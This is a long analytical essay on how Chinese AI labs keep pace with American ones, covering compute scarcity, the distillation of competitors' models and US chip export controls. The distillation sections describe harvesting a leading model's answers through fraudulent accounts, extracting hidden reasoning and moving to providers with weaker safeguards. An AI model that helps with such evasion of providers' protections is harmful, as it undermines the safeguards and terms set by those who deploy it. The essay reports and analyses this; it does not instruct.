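DeepSeek is the usual example of a lab that a shortage made more inventive. In the 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, Liang said his lab studied new model structures to get stronger models from limited resources. V3's final run used less than a tenth as many chip-hours as Meta's Llama 3.1, which came out a few months earlier and trained on better chips. One participant in a discussion translated in Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* said that many methods in DeepSeek's papers aim to cut hardware costs.

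According to The Low Down, Liang told his investors in 2026 that American labs don't develop this skill because they don't have to. Lin made a similar point in Beijing, saying that poorer labs have to design their algorithms together with the systems that run them, while rich labs have little incentive to do so and sometimes seem to waste chips on models that turn out to be useless.

A shortage of chips is only part of the explanation, because most of China's other labs were short of chips too, and they were copying Llama. DeepSeek was the only Chinese company outside the technology giants with a reserve of 10,000 A100s, Nvidia's previous generation of chips. The idea for DeepSeek's attention design came to a young researcher after he had summarised how such designs had evolved. Another researcher told Waves that most companies would have dropped the idea at the planning stage for lack of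 confidence.

DeepSeek's inventions also took a lot of computation. Seven of the 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue took more than $10^{23}$ operations, three of them DeepSeek's. A cap on computation at GPT-2's level would have ruled out all three. American companies with plenty of chips also worked on saving memory, and one of them developed grouped-query attention. Scarcity seems to have steered DeepSeek towards efficiency, but DeepSeek still needed a good many chips to develop its methods. A lab with a tenth as many might have had the same idea but been unable to test it in a large model.

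### How a chip shortage becomes a knowledge gap

Restricting a follower's chips therefore also restricts what it discovers, but the effect builds slowly. Suppose a follower's methods are as good as the leaders' when the restriction starts. The leaders' methods then improve threefold a year, while the chip shortage limits the follower's improvement to a factor of 1.7, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale. After one year the leaders' methods are 1.7 times as efficient as the follower's, and after two years they are three times as efficient. With the leaders' effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that threefold gap adds about five months to the lag, on top of the delay from having fewer chips for the final run.

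The gap would also outlast the restriction, because the follower would still have to run the experiments it had missed. The evidence supports this part of Liang's claim best. The stronger version, in which compute explains every difference, holds only if chips and people are close to perfect complements, and only one of the two estimates suggests they are.

Unlike a chip shortage, secrecy leaves a follower's ability to make its own discoveries intact. OpenAI did not disclose how it trained o1, but DeepSeek still had its chips, and it found and published a method of its own. Rediscovery takes experiments, though, so secrecy does the most harm to labs with the fewest chips. If Z.ai had to spend $50 million finding out what OpenAI already knew, that would use more than a quarter of its $190 million exploration budget. The same search would have used about 1% of OpenAI's.

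Publication reduces this disadvantage, because anyone who reads DeepSeek's paper on multi-head latent attention gets the result without using 175,000 chip-hours or months of a team's time. A follower with few chips can keep its methods close to the leaders' as long as it has access to others' discoveries. The threefold gap in the example opens only without that access.

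## How withheld knowledge reaches followers anyway

Followers can read papers, download models, hire people who have worked at other labs, steal files, or train on the answers that the leaders' products give, which is called distillation. Now that the leaders publish little, followers probably learn the most from distillation. American and Chinese companies disagree about how much of it happens.

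### Papers and open-weight models

Reading papers is the easiest way to learn a lab's methods, but many of the useful ones now come from followers. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, told reporters in July 2026 that the company makes its core techniques and papers public, according to 李 (2026) in the National Business Daily report *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. Competitors can therefore study how Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, limits the computation it needs. It uses a form of attention whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than with the square of the length as in ordinary attention. It also activates only 16 of its 896 experts, the sub-networks that share the work. Moonshot says changes like these make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2.

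An open-weight release lets other labs inspect the network's structure, run it, train it further, and use it to generate as much training data as they like. It does not show them the original training data, the order of the training steps or the experiments that failed. Western companies learn this way too. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, puts the share of new open-model adaptations based on Alibaba's Qwen at 69% in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. Thinking Machines, an American lab, pre-trained its Inkling model itself but began the supervised part of post-training with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

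Because the leaders release neither the recipes nor the parameters of their best models, open releases mostly pass knowledge among followers, and from followers to leaders. But they can also spread some of the leaders' knowledge indirectly. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, the others can train freely on that developer's model.

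### People who change jobs

Someone who has worked at a leading lab knows things that were never published, such as which promising ideas failed and what a training run looks like when it is going well. A recruit who tells a new employer that three of its five candidate methods don't work might save it months of experiments. But recruits can't bring the rest of their team, they can't bring data or code without stealing it, and what they know goes out of date. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a researcher who left two years ago knows methods that need nine times as much compute as the current ones.

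Among the heads of Chinese research teams, Yao is the clearest case of a researcher hired from a leading lab, having moved from OpenAI to Tencent. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States and turned down a job at Apple because he wanted to start a company, according to Antena 3's *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială*, a Romanian version of a CNN story. He finished before the leading labs stopped publishing, so his American training was in research that was then largely public. Employers rarely disclose what their recruits taught them, so how much knowledge spreads through hiring is guesswork. Job moves are probably one reason the three American leaders have stayed close together while hiding their methods from one another. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI.

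### Theft

A thief can take whatever a lab has written down. The best-known case at a leading lab involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. US prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with copying more than 500 confidential files while secretly working with companies in China. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

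Ding's files described Google's AI chips and data centres, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The files would help a company build its own computing clusters more than they would help a lab that already has chips find a better training recipe, and nobody has publicly linked them to a Chinese model. Aschenbrenner feared that China would steal the leaders' training methods, which is a different kind of theft. We can't judge from the Ding case how common undetected thefts are, because they never reach a court.

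A follower that stole the parameters of a leader's model would immediately have that model's abilities, without needing to know how it was trained. CNAS notes that American companies have spent heavily on protecting their parameters, but that distillation gets around this protection because it needs only the model's answers.

### How distillation works

Distillation means giving tasks to a capable model, the teacher, and training another model, the student, on its responses. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that distillation appeals to researchers because it generates good training data automatically, and the volume of such data does much to determine how advanced a model becomes. Leading labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about labs that distil a competitor's model without permission.

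Suppose a lab wants its model to repair faulty software. It collects 100,000 faulty programs, has the teacher model fix each one, and discards the repairs that fail tests. It then trains the student model on the remaining transcripts, adjusting the student's parameters so that each token the teacher wrote becomes more likely. The transcripts are more useful if they include the teacher's reasoning, because a student trained only on the finished programs gets no examples of how to reach them. This is one reason labs hide their models' reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1.

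The teacher can also create the tasks, clean up data from other sources, and grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. CNAS points out that checking a sum takes little ability, but judging whether a whole codebase was correctly converted to another programming language takes a very capable model. Followers are short of models that can grade such work, and a leader's model can do it.

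All of this saves a follower money and staff time. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that 16 million suspect exchanges with Anthropic's Claude (each a request and its answer) contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), a Brazilian news report citing Fortune, gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Fable, Anthropic's most expensive widely available model. Even at that price, all those tokens would cost between $7.5 million and $20 million, or 4% to 11% of Z.ai's yearly exploration budget. Paying skilled people to write that much text would cost far more.

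Distillation also spares the student much of the trial and error in reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek published R1, it compared two copies of an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The copy trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning that had produced R1-Zero scored 47.0% on the AIME mathematics test, while the copy trained on R1's solutions scored 72.6%. Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen3 models describes a variant of distillation in which the student attempts each problem and the teacher grades the attempt. A student trained this way scored 74.4% on AIME, against 55.0% for plain copying, and the training used about a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning needed. Alibaba was working with its own models, though, and an outsider who sees only a teacher's text has less to learn from.

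The student must already be a strong model before distillation starts, and the follower has to pay for that pre-training. The teacher's answers do not reveal its network design, training settings or the methods that made it cheap to train. A lab that distils Claude may get a model that codes a bit like Claude, but it doesn't learn how to build the next Claude more cheaply than Anthropic can.

### Why the student stops at its teacher

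Write $T(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the teacher gives answer $y$ to task $x$, and $S(y \mid x)$ for the student's probability of giving the same answer. Training on the teacher's text minimises the student's average surprise at the teacher's answers, which splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim T}\left[\ln S(y \mid x)\right] = H(T) + \mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, S)$$

$H(T)$ measures how varied the teacher's answers are, which the student can't change. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's answers are from the teacher's. It is never negative and reaches zero only when the two models behave identically, so a student that learns perfectly also copies its teacher's mistakes. In DeepSeek's experiment, the small model scored 72.6%, still below the 79.8% its teacher, R1, scored.

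A lab can get somewhat past this limit by filtering the teacher's answers. If the teacher solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time, the probability of at least one success in 16 attempts is $1 - 0.7^{16}$, or 99.7%. A student that trains only on the successes may then solve such problems more reliably than its teacher. But the lab needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and filtering doesn't help with problems that the teacher never solves. To solve those, a lab has to do its own reinforcement learning, with its own tasks and graders, as the leaders do.

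A lab that distills another lab's model also learns mostly what it asked about. In an April 2026 memo described by ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that distilled products appear to perform comparably to the originals "on select benchmarks". If he is right, test scores will make a distilled follower look closer to the leaders than it is. A follower that copies each new model also can't start until the model is released, so it stays behind by at least the time it takes to collect the answers and train on them. Collection can start quickly, though. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during one Chinese lab's distillation campaign, the lab redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

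### What the American companies allege

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the labs were after skills in reasoning, coding and using software tools, and that it had linked each campaign to its lab with high confidence, using network addresses and the technical details of requests.

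If the three labs had shared Lambert's tokens equally, each would have had about 8 to 21 times as much data as the supervised training data behind DeepSeek's R1, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS overstates the difference as orders of magnitude. The shares were also far from equal, since DeepSeek made only about 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, it collected between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than it had used for R1. Based on the February figures, distillation from Claude can't have been a large part of DeepSeek's training data, although DeepSeek may have used other companies' models as well.

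The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are much larger.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (at least) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
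| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million. If "May to July" means all three months, DeepSeek's daily average was more than half of Alibaba's while Anthropic was counting. Anthropic also accused SenseTime and MiniMax but gave no totals for them. Anthropic says Alibaba used the collected reasoning to train three generations of Qwen models, 3.5 to 3.7.

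Many of these exchanges probably never became training data. Anthropic says that during one ten-day period, Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly used Claude to answer some of their own customers and saved at least some of the answers. Alibaba used Claude for help with its training software and with research on model design, which is ordinary work for a coding assistant. In that work, Claude was helping Alibaba make its own discoveries, which distillation alone doesn't do.

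In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI again accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs (Taipei Times, 2026). In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts, starting in early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of its models, and linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. That is far below Anthropic's figures, and OpenAI said the attempts did not necessarily succeed. The busiest days were 24 and 25 July, a week after K3 came out, so anything extracted on those days could only have helped a later model.

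### Moonshot's denial

In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model while developing K3, according to The Insider's Russian-language news report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Beijing had earlier called such complaints from American companies baseless.

Huang Zhenxin denied the charge the same month, in response to a rumour that K3 was a small distilled model. He said its leap in performance came from original changes to its architecture, not from copying an existing model. He also credited an optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters during training, that gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens as other methods get out of 40 trillion. That sounds like the doubling Yang described in January, six months before K3, so it may not explain much of K3's improvement over Moonshot's previous model.

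The accusation could be true even if Huang is right. The architecture and the optimizer determine how much Moonshot gets out of pre-training, while the reasoning that Anthropic says Moonshot collected from Claude to train its models mostly helps in post-training. A lab could invent a better form of attention and also train on Claude's answers. But distillation alone could not have produced a model of K3's size, which needs an enormous pre-training run. According to 李, even Dean Ball, an OpenAI official who attacked K3 in public, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

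Anthropic's September report neither repeats nor supports Kratsios's claim that Moonshot copied Fable. It says Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older and weaker line of models, and it mentions only one distillation case that involved Fable or anything stronger. That case seems to be Z.ai's failed attempt. Kratsios may have had other information.

### How far outsiders have checked

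Outsiders have confirmed very little. In July, Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers had pointed to the lack of evidence and to K3's technical innovations. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, on the security news site CyberScoop, that OpenAI had offered no hard evidence that people linked to Moonshot were responsible. Tom's Hardware added that OpenAI's post did not disclose how many of the 4,000 users had links to Moonshot. Anthropic's September report lists web domains and network addresses that other investigators can look up for some of its hacking and fraud cases, but none for the distillation campaigns.

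The accusations have some support from other parties. Anthropic said in February that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms. Exame reported that on 8 September the FBI and two other US security agencies named six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, and said they had systematically mined American models since 2024. The agencies may have relied on the companies' own reports, in which case their alert is not an independent check. Independent security researchers showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from several companies' models, and the companies have since fixed the flaw. This makes the accusations plausible but doesn't show who did it.

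One clue is that K3 sometimes introduces itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published an analysis that found this in a significant share of its answers, The Insider reports. But a model can also pick up the name from the large amount of Claude's writing on the internet, much as DeepSeek's V3 picked up answers by OpenAI's models. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports that outside researchers who noticed odd signs in some open-weight models stressed that they had no proof.

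Politicians often hear firmer claims about distillation. Yusuf Mahmood, a think-tank witness, told a House committee that DeepSeek had used a distillation attack to create R1, though DeepSeek had denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples.

Chinese labs very likely used American models' outputs on a large scale, because the American companies have seen the traffic and independently describe similar behaviour. Nobody has established how much the outputs improved Chinese models. According to CNAS, a clean test would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and need data that only the Chinese labs have. Comparing test scores doesn't settle the question either, because Chinese models come closest to American ones on coding and science, which may be easy to distil but are also the subjects a lab with few resources would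 work on first.

CNAS still infers that distillation must be effective, since it would otherwise be a "remarkable strategic error" for such competitive firms. That argument is weak, because something that costs at most $20 million is worth trying even for a modest gain. CNAS also makes a better argument: China has few companies that sell expert-written training data, so its labs have to get such data elsewhere. This fits Liang's remark that DeepSeek trailed in high-quality labelling.

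Anthropic argued in February that people wrongly treat the progress of Chinese labs as evidence that export controls have failed, because that progress depends in significant part on American models. This is reasonable up to a point, though Anthropic supports export controls and competes with these labs. It also said that distilling on a large scale takes advanced chips, which is only partly true. A follower needs chips to train its own model, but the American company's chips generate the answers it trains on, so a follower short of compute gains more from distillation than one with plenty.

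### What happened when the leaders tightened access

In 2026 the leading labs began to close this channel. In April they started sharing information about suspicious activity. Anthropic also strengthened its systems for detecting distillation and banned accounts, and it has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to distil Fable's skill in computer security but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai's staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model because they judged the protections there to be weaker.

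Reuters reported on 26 November that the safeguards were delaying Chinese releases. Its story, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, relies on unnamed sources. One said better safeguards had partly held up Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters planned for November. Another said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because data from Anthropic and OpenAI had become hard to get. Neither Chinese company answered Reuters' questions.

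The measured delay is short so far. Z.ai still hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year until new US rules on renting chips abroad threatened to push it into 2027. The earlier slip was therefore about a month, and the safeguards caused only part of it. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4, built on an older model, that same week. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that he expected safeguards to hurt these intermediate releases first, because they depend on post-training, while chip limits would hurt the large pre-training runs. GLM-5.4 doesn't fit that prediction well, unless it would have been better or earlier with Claude's help.

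If the sources are right, Z.ai fell behind partly because it could not produce good training data on its own, which supports the knowledge side of the argument. Claude's answers also save compute, so losing them is much like losing chips in mathematics and in code that comes with tests, where a lab with more chips could generate and check its own data. The comparison is much weaker where only a better model or a skilled person can judge the answer. Liang had told his investors that neither money nor chips limited the pace of that work at DeepSeek.

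But Aschenbrenner worried about a different kind of secrecy, the withholding of recipes. A leader could publish every recipe and still refuse to sell its model's answers to competitors. Until 2026 the leaders mostly kept their recipes secret but sold their models' answers, and DeepSeek caught up with o1 under those conditions. That episode therefore may not show how quickly followers would catch up if they could get neither.

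All the leaders would have to close the channel for that to happen. Moonshot switched to Google and Meta, and Z.ai switched to models elsewhere with weaker safeguards, which suggests that a follower cut off from one teacher model moves to the next best and loses only the difference in ability between them. Labs can also keep using open models such as Kimi K2.5, because nobody can withdraw parameters that people have already downloaded, though a model trained on Kimi's outputs learns only what Kimi can do.

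## How chip controls work and where they leak

Chips are easier to control than models that people have already downloaded, because they are physical goods and very few factories can make the best ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, lists the chips that sellers need a licence to ship to certain buyers or countries. It also announces how it will judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial" a seller can expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" leaves the answer open. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including most of Nvidia's, which come from Taiwan.

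### From the H100 to the H200

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, restricted chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's H100 exceeded both limits. Nvidia then made the H800, which matched the H100's peak speed but stayed under the limit on data exchange, so Chinese companies could buy it without a licence until October 2023. They kept using it long afterwards. According to HK01's *黃仁勳辭職風波加劇不確定性 中國AI大模型迎至暗時刻？*, an article on a Hong Kong news site, the technical reports for both DeepSeek's V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 list the H800 as the training chip. Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, 21 months after BIS stopped the sales.

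In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange limit and began judging chips by their speed and by their speed relative to their size, which caught the H800. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It also required a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever the buyer was, so a Chinese company could no longer get around the ban by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS had to restate this requirement in May 2026, when exporters had become unsure whether it still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

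Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. It has about 15% of the H100's peak speed but more and faster memory. That makes it poor for pre-training but quite good at running a finished model, a job that depends heavily on memory. It could help with reinforcement learning for the same reason. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and in July the government said it would grant the licences.

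The H200 decision of January 2026 went further. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and much more memory, so it is better than the chip BIS restricted in 2022. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review and capped shipments to China at half the volume sold in the United States. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the conditions of export also required the exporter to make sure that no banned user could reach the chips, even remotely, and the Chinese importer to vet its own customers.

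Other rules in the series targeted China's ability to make its own chips. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip's processor, along with more chip-making equipment. In January 2025 it told factories and packaging firms abroad to presume that an advanced chip was restricted unless they could show otherwise. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued the same month, would have set up worldwide licensing, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

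### The rule on rented computing

None of these rules clearly covered renting chips. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyer's commentary in National Law Review, traces the gap to the 2023 rule, which restricted chips "for an entity" headquartered in China but left unclear whether this applied when a foreign data centre kept the chips and sold Chinese customers time on them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of advanced chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the seller ships nothing to the user.

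On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule to close the gap, and it took effect three days later. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires sellers to get a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, "a significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case.

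"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, multiply its speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

$$990 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800 \qquad\qquad \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760$$

The threshold is roughly 750 H100s, according to Reuters. In the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai's report *"中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター*, an S&P Global Ratings analyst put it at about one megawatt of power, low enough to cover most data centres. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company export more than twice as much without a licence.

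DeepSeek's V3 cluster of 2,048 H800s would be nearly three times the limit, but the 512 chips that trained R1 would be under it, so a Chinese lab could still do reinforcement learning on the scale of early 2025 without anyone needing a licence. It could perhaps also rent a few hundred chips in each of several data centres, because the threshold applies to one data centre or to several that share work as a single system. That would help with experiments but not with a large pre-training run. However, *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, notes that the rule does not specify whether the threshold counts one customer's access or that of all the restricted customers in the building. If it counts all of them, a few small Chinese tenants could together use up the allowance.

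The rule also applies to chips after delivery. If a data centre in, say, Norway starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. A seller has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't give enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a violation. Data centres that American companies run abroad are not exempt from this part of the rule.

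Operators that were already supplying Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". According to VOA, BIS confirmed in guidance on 1 December that the deadline is 17 February 2027. On AnJie Broad's reading, operators must have the licence by then, not just a pending application.

BIS separately requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for, because it thinks there is a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Sellers don't need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but they must file regular reports. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

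An exemption still lets data centres serve China's internet companies without a licence if the chips only rank or suggest products and content and the exporter reports the arrangement. ByteDance could keep using rented Nvidia chips to choose TikTok videos, but it couldn't train a language model on the same chips.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not say which prohibition the licences for existing operators would lift. BIS also argues that some rentals have been illegal since 2023, including those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing. A commentator in the National Law Review found this claim comical. Still, data centre operators that need Nvidia's next generation of chips have a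 strong reason to comply without waiting for a court to rule.

### How much compute gets through

Estimates of China's supply are rough, and the best ones concern rented compute. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the advisory firm Hutong Research, said in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing available to Chinese firms. The article also cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Chinese firms would be able to use the equivalent of about one million H100s overseas at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. The institute made that projection before the new rule.

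If both estimates are right and cover the same firms, the total supply at the end of 2026 is about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, of which 2.3 million are in China. The 20,000 chips that Liang said DeepSeek had in May would be about 0.6% of that total. Much of the rest presumably belongs to companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which also use AI chips for advertising, video and cloud customers. Liang's complaint that too many Chinese companies share the country's chips looks reasonable on these numbers.

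They also allow a guess at how far the rule could set back the average Chinese lab. Losing 30% of its compute would put a lab about 1.6 months further behind if the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The loss would be larger by the end of 2027, because the lab would also miss the growth in rented compute. In the worst case, with no growth in the supply inside China, Chinese firms would have 2.3 million H100-equivalents instead of the 5.1 million they could have had, and the extra lag would be 3.5 months. The actual lag should be shorter, since the supply inside China will grow and BIS may grant some licences, but labs that rent far more than the average could be set back further.

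Chips that met the rules were the largest source for years, and Wang estimates that Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. The US and Chinese governments now both limit how many more arrive. The Straits Times cites a Reuters report of 5 November that the Chinese authorities had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, while urging companies to buy Chinese chips. Those H200s have at least as much computing power as the same number of H100s, which by the Institute for Progress's figure is more than half of what Chinese firms could rent overseas. Nvidia has since confirmed that it stopped shipping the H200 to China, although it had received some licences.

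Stockpiles matter less over time. DeepSeek's 10,000 A100s gave it an early start, and it trained good models in 2024 and 2025 on the H800s it bought in 2023. But most of the chips Liang counted in May 2026 had arrived in the previous two months. They may have been H20s, H200s or chips in a foreign data centre.

Nobody can measure smuggling well. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had entered China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many chips could supply several labs the size of DeepSeek, but they provide much less compute than the rented chips. Chinese companies had less reason to smuggle chips while they could rent them openly, so the November rule may well increase smuggling. The licence requirement for the five countries is partly a precaution against that.

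Money limits the supply too. HK01 cites an Epoch AI estimate from October that the combined AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies was about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Even without controls, those companies could not match American spending unless investors or a parent company's other businesses paid for it. New funding has improved DeepSeek's position. Liang told his investors that an Nvidia server paid for itself in about ten months, and that DeepSeek would buy as many as it could get at a reasonable price.

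### Huawei's chips

The remaining source is Chinese-made chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend series. The Standard (2026) reports Chinese media calculations of how many chips it would take to train a 2-trillion-parameter model, the size DeepSeek is working on. The counts mean little without a training time, but their ratios are informative.

| Chip | Number needed |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 30,000 |
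| Nvidia B200 | 15,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | around 60,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 series | around 30,000 |

On these figures, Huawei's 910C is worth half an H100 and its newer 950 is worth a whole one, which would put Huawei level with a chip Nvidia launched in 2022. Liang rated the 950 lower, estimating that a model of the largest size would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 950s. That makes a 950 worth a quarter of a GB300, while the media's figures make it worth half a B200. The GB300 is newer and faster than the B200, but that probably explains only part of the difference.

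Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Wang says Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips into one machine, can rival Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 NVL72 on some measures. The CloudMatrix costs $8 million, too much for smaller AI developers, and uses more than five times as many chips as the Nvidia machine, from a supply that is already short.

The supply of Chinese-made chips is the harder problem. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would be able to make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If each equaled half an H100, that output was at most 100,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of what Chinese firms could rent overseas at the end of 2026. Huawei has probably increased its output since then, and Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked. But Benjamin Ho, a strategist at Maybank, told The Straits Times that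 China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

DeepSeek is nevertheless planning around Huawei. Liang told his investors that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, or by early 2027, according to The Standard. He called the plan one of the company's biggest strategic bets and thought Huawei would match Nvidia's performance within a few years. Ho put the wait at more than a year, which doesn't fit a delivery within ten months of the meeting, so either the wait has grown since Liang spoke or DeepSeek had ordered well before then.

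To move a model from Nvidia chips to others, engineers also have to rewrite and retune software built around CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. People in the Chinese industry told the South China Morning Post in August that a move to Huawei's Ascend chips could add at least 50% to the time and cost, according to HK01. At that rate a four-month training project would take at least six months. Engineers only have to do much of this work once, so labs that do it early should benefit later. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Zhipu and DeepSeek had been working with Huawei, while Moonshot and Alibaba relied more heavily on Nvidia chips overseas.

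### What the November rule has done so far

By early December the rule had been in force for about two weeks, and the deadline for existing operators was still more than two months away. Almost everything so far has come from companies acting early out of caution, and the largest effects people describe are forecasts. Much of the table relies on press reports citing unnamed sources, but Tencent and Alibaba spoke on the record.

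| Company | What had happened | What people forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre; looked harder for compute to rent in Europe | Twelve months or more between major releases, up from six, if it loses all overseas access; Kimi K4 around mid-2027 |
| Z.ai | Had not released GLM-5.5 by late November as planned | Release in the first quarter of 2027 or later |
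| Tencent | No change reported | Longer development of a future Hunyuan model |
| Alibaba | No change reported | Possible cut to its long-term target for data centres |
| ByteDance | Bankers paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve it | None reported |
| Nvidia | Told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand | None reported |

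Moonshot's forecast is the most striking, but the person who gave it to Reuters was describing what would happen if the company lost all its overseas compute, and BIS has promised to consider licences one by one. The forecast is still believable. If each major release needs a fixed amount of computation, doubling the interval between releases means that a lab has lost about half its compute, and Moonshot rents its chips and prefers overseas providers. Its last three major models came out in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so a release in mid-2027 would be about six months later than its usual pace suggests. Moonshot could instead keep to its schedule by training a smaller model. Using half the compute would leave it about three months further behind, again assuming 15-fold growth.

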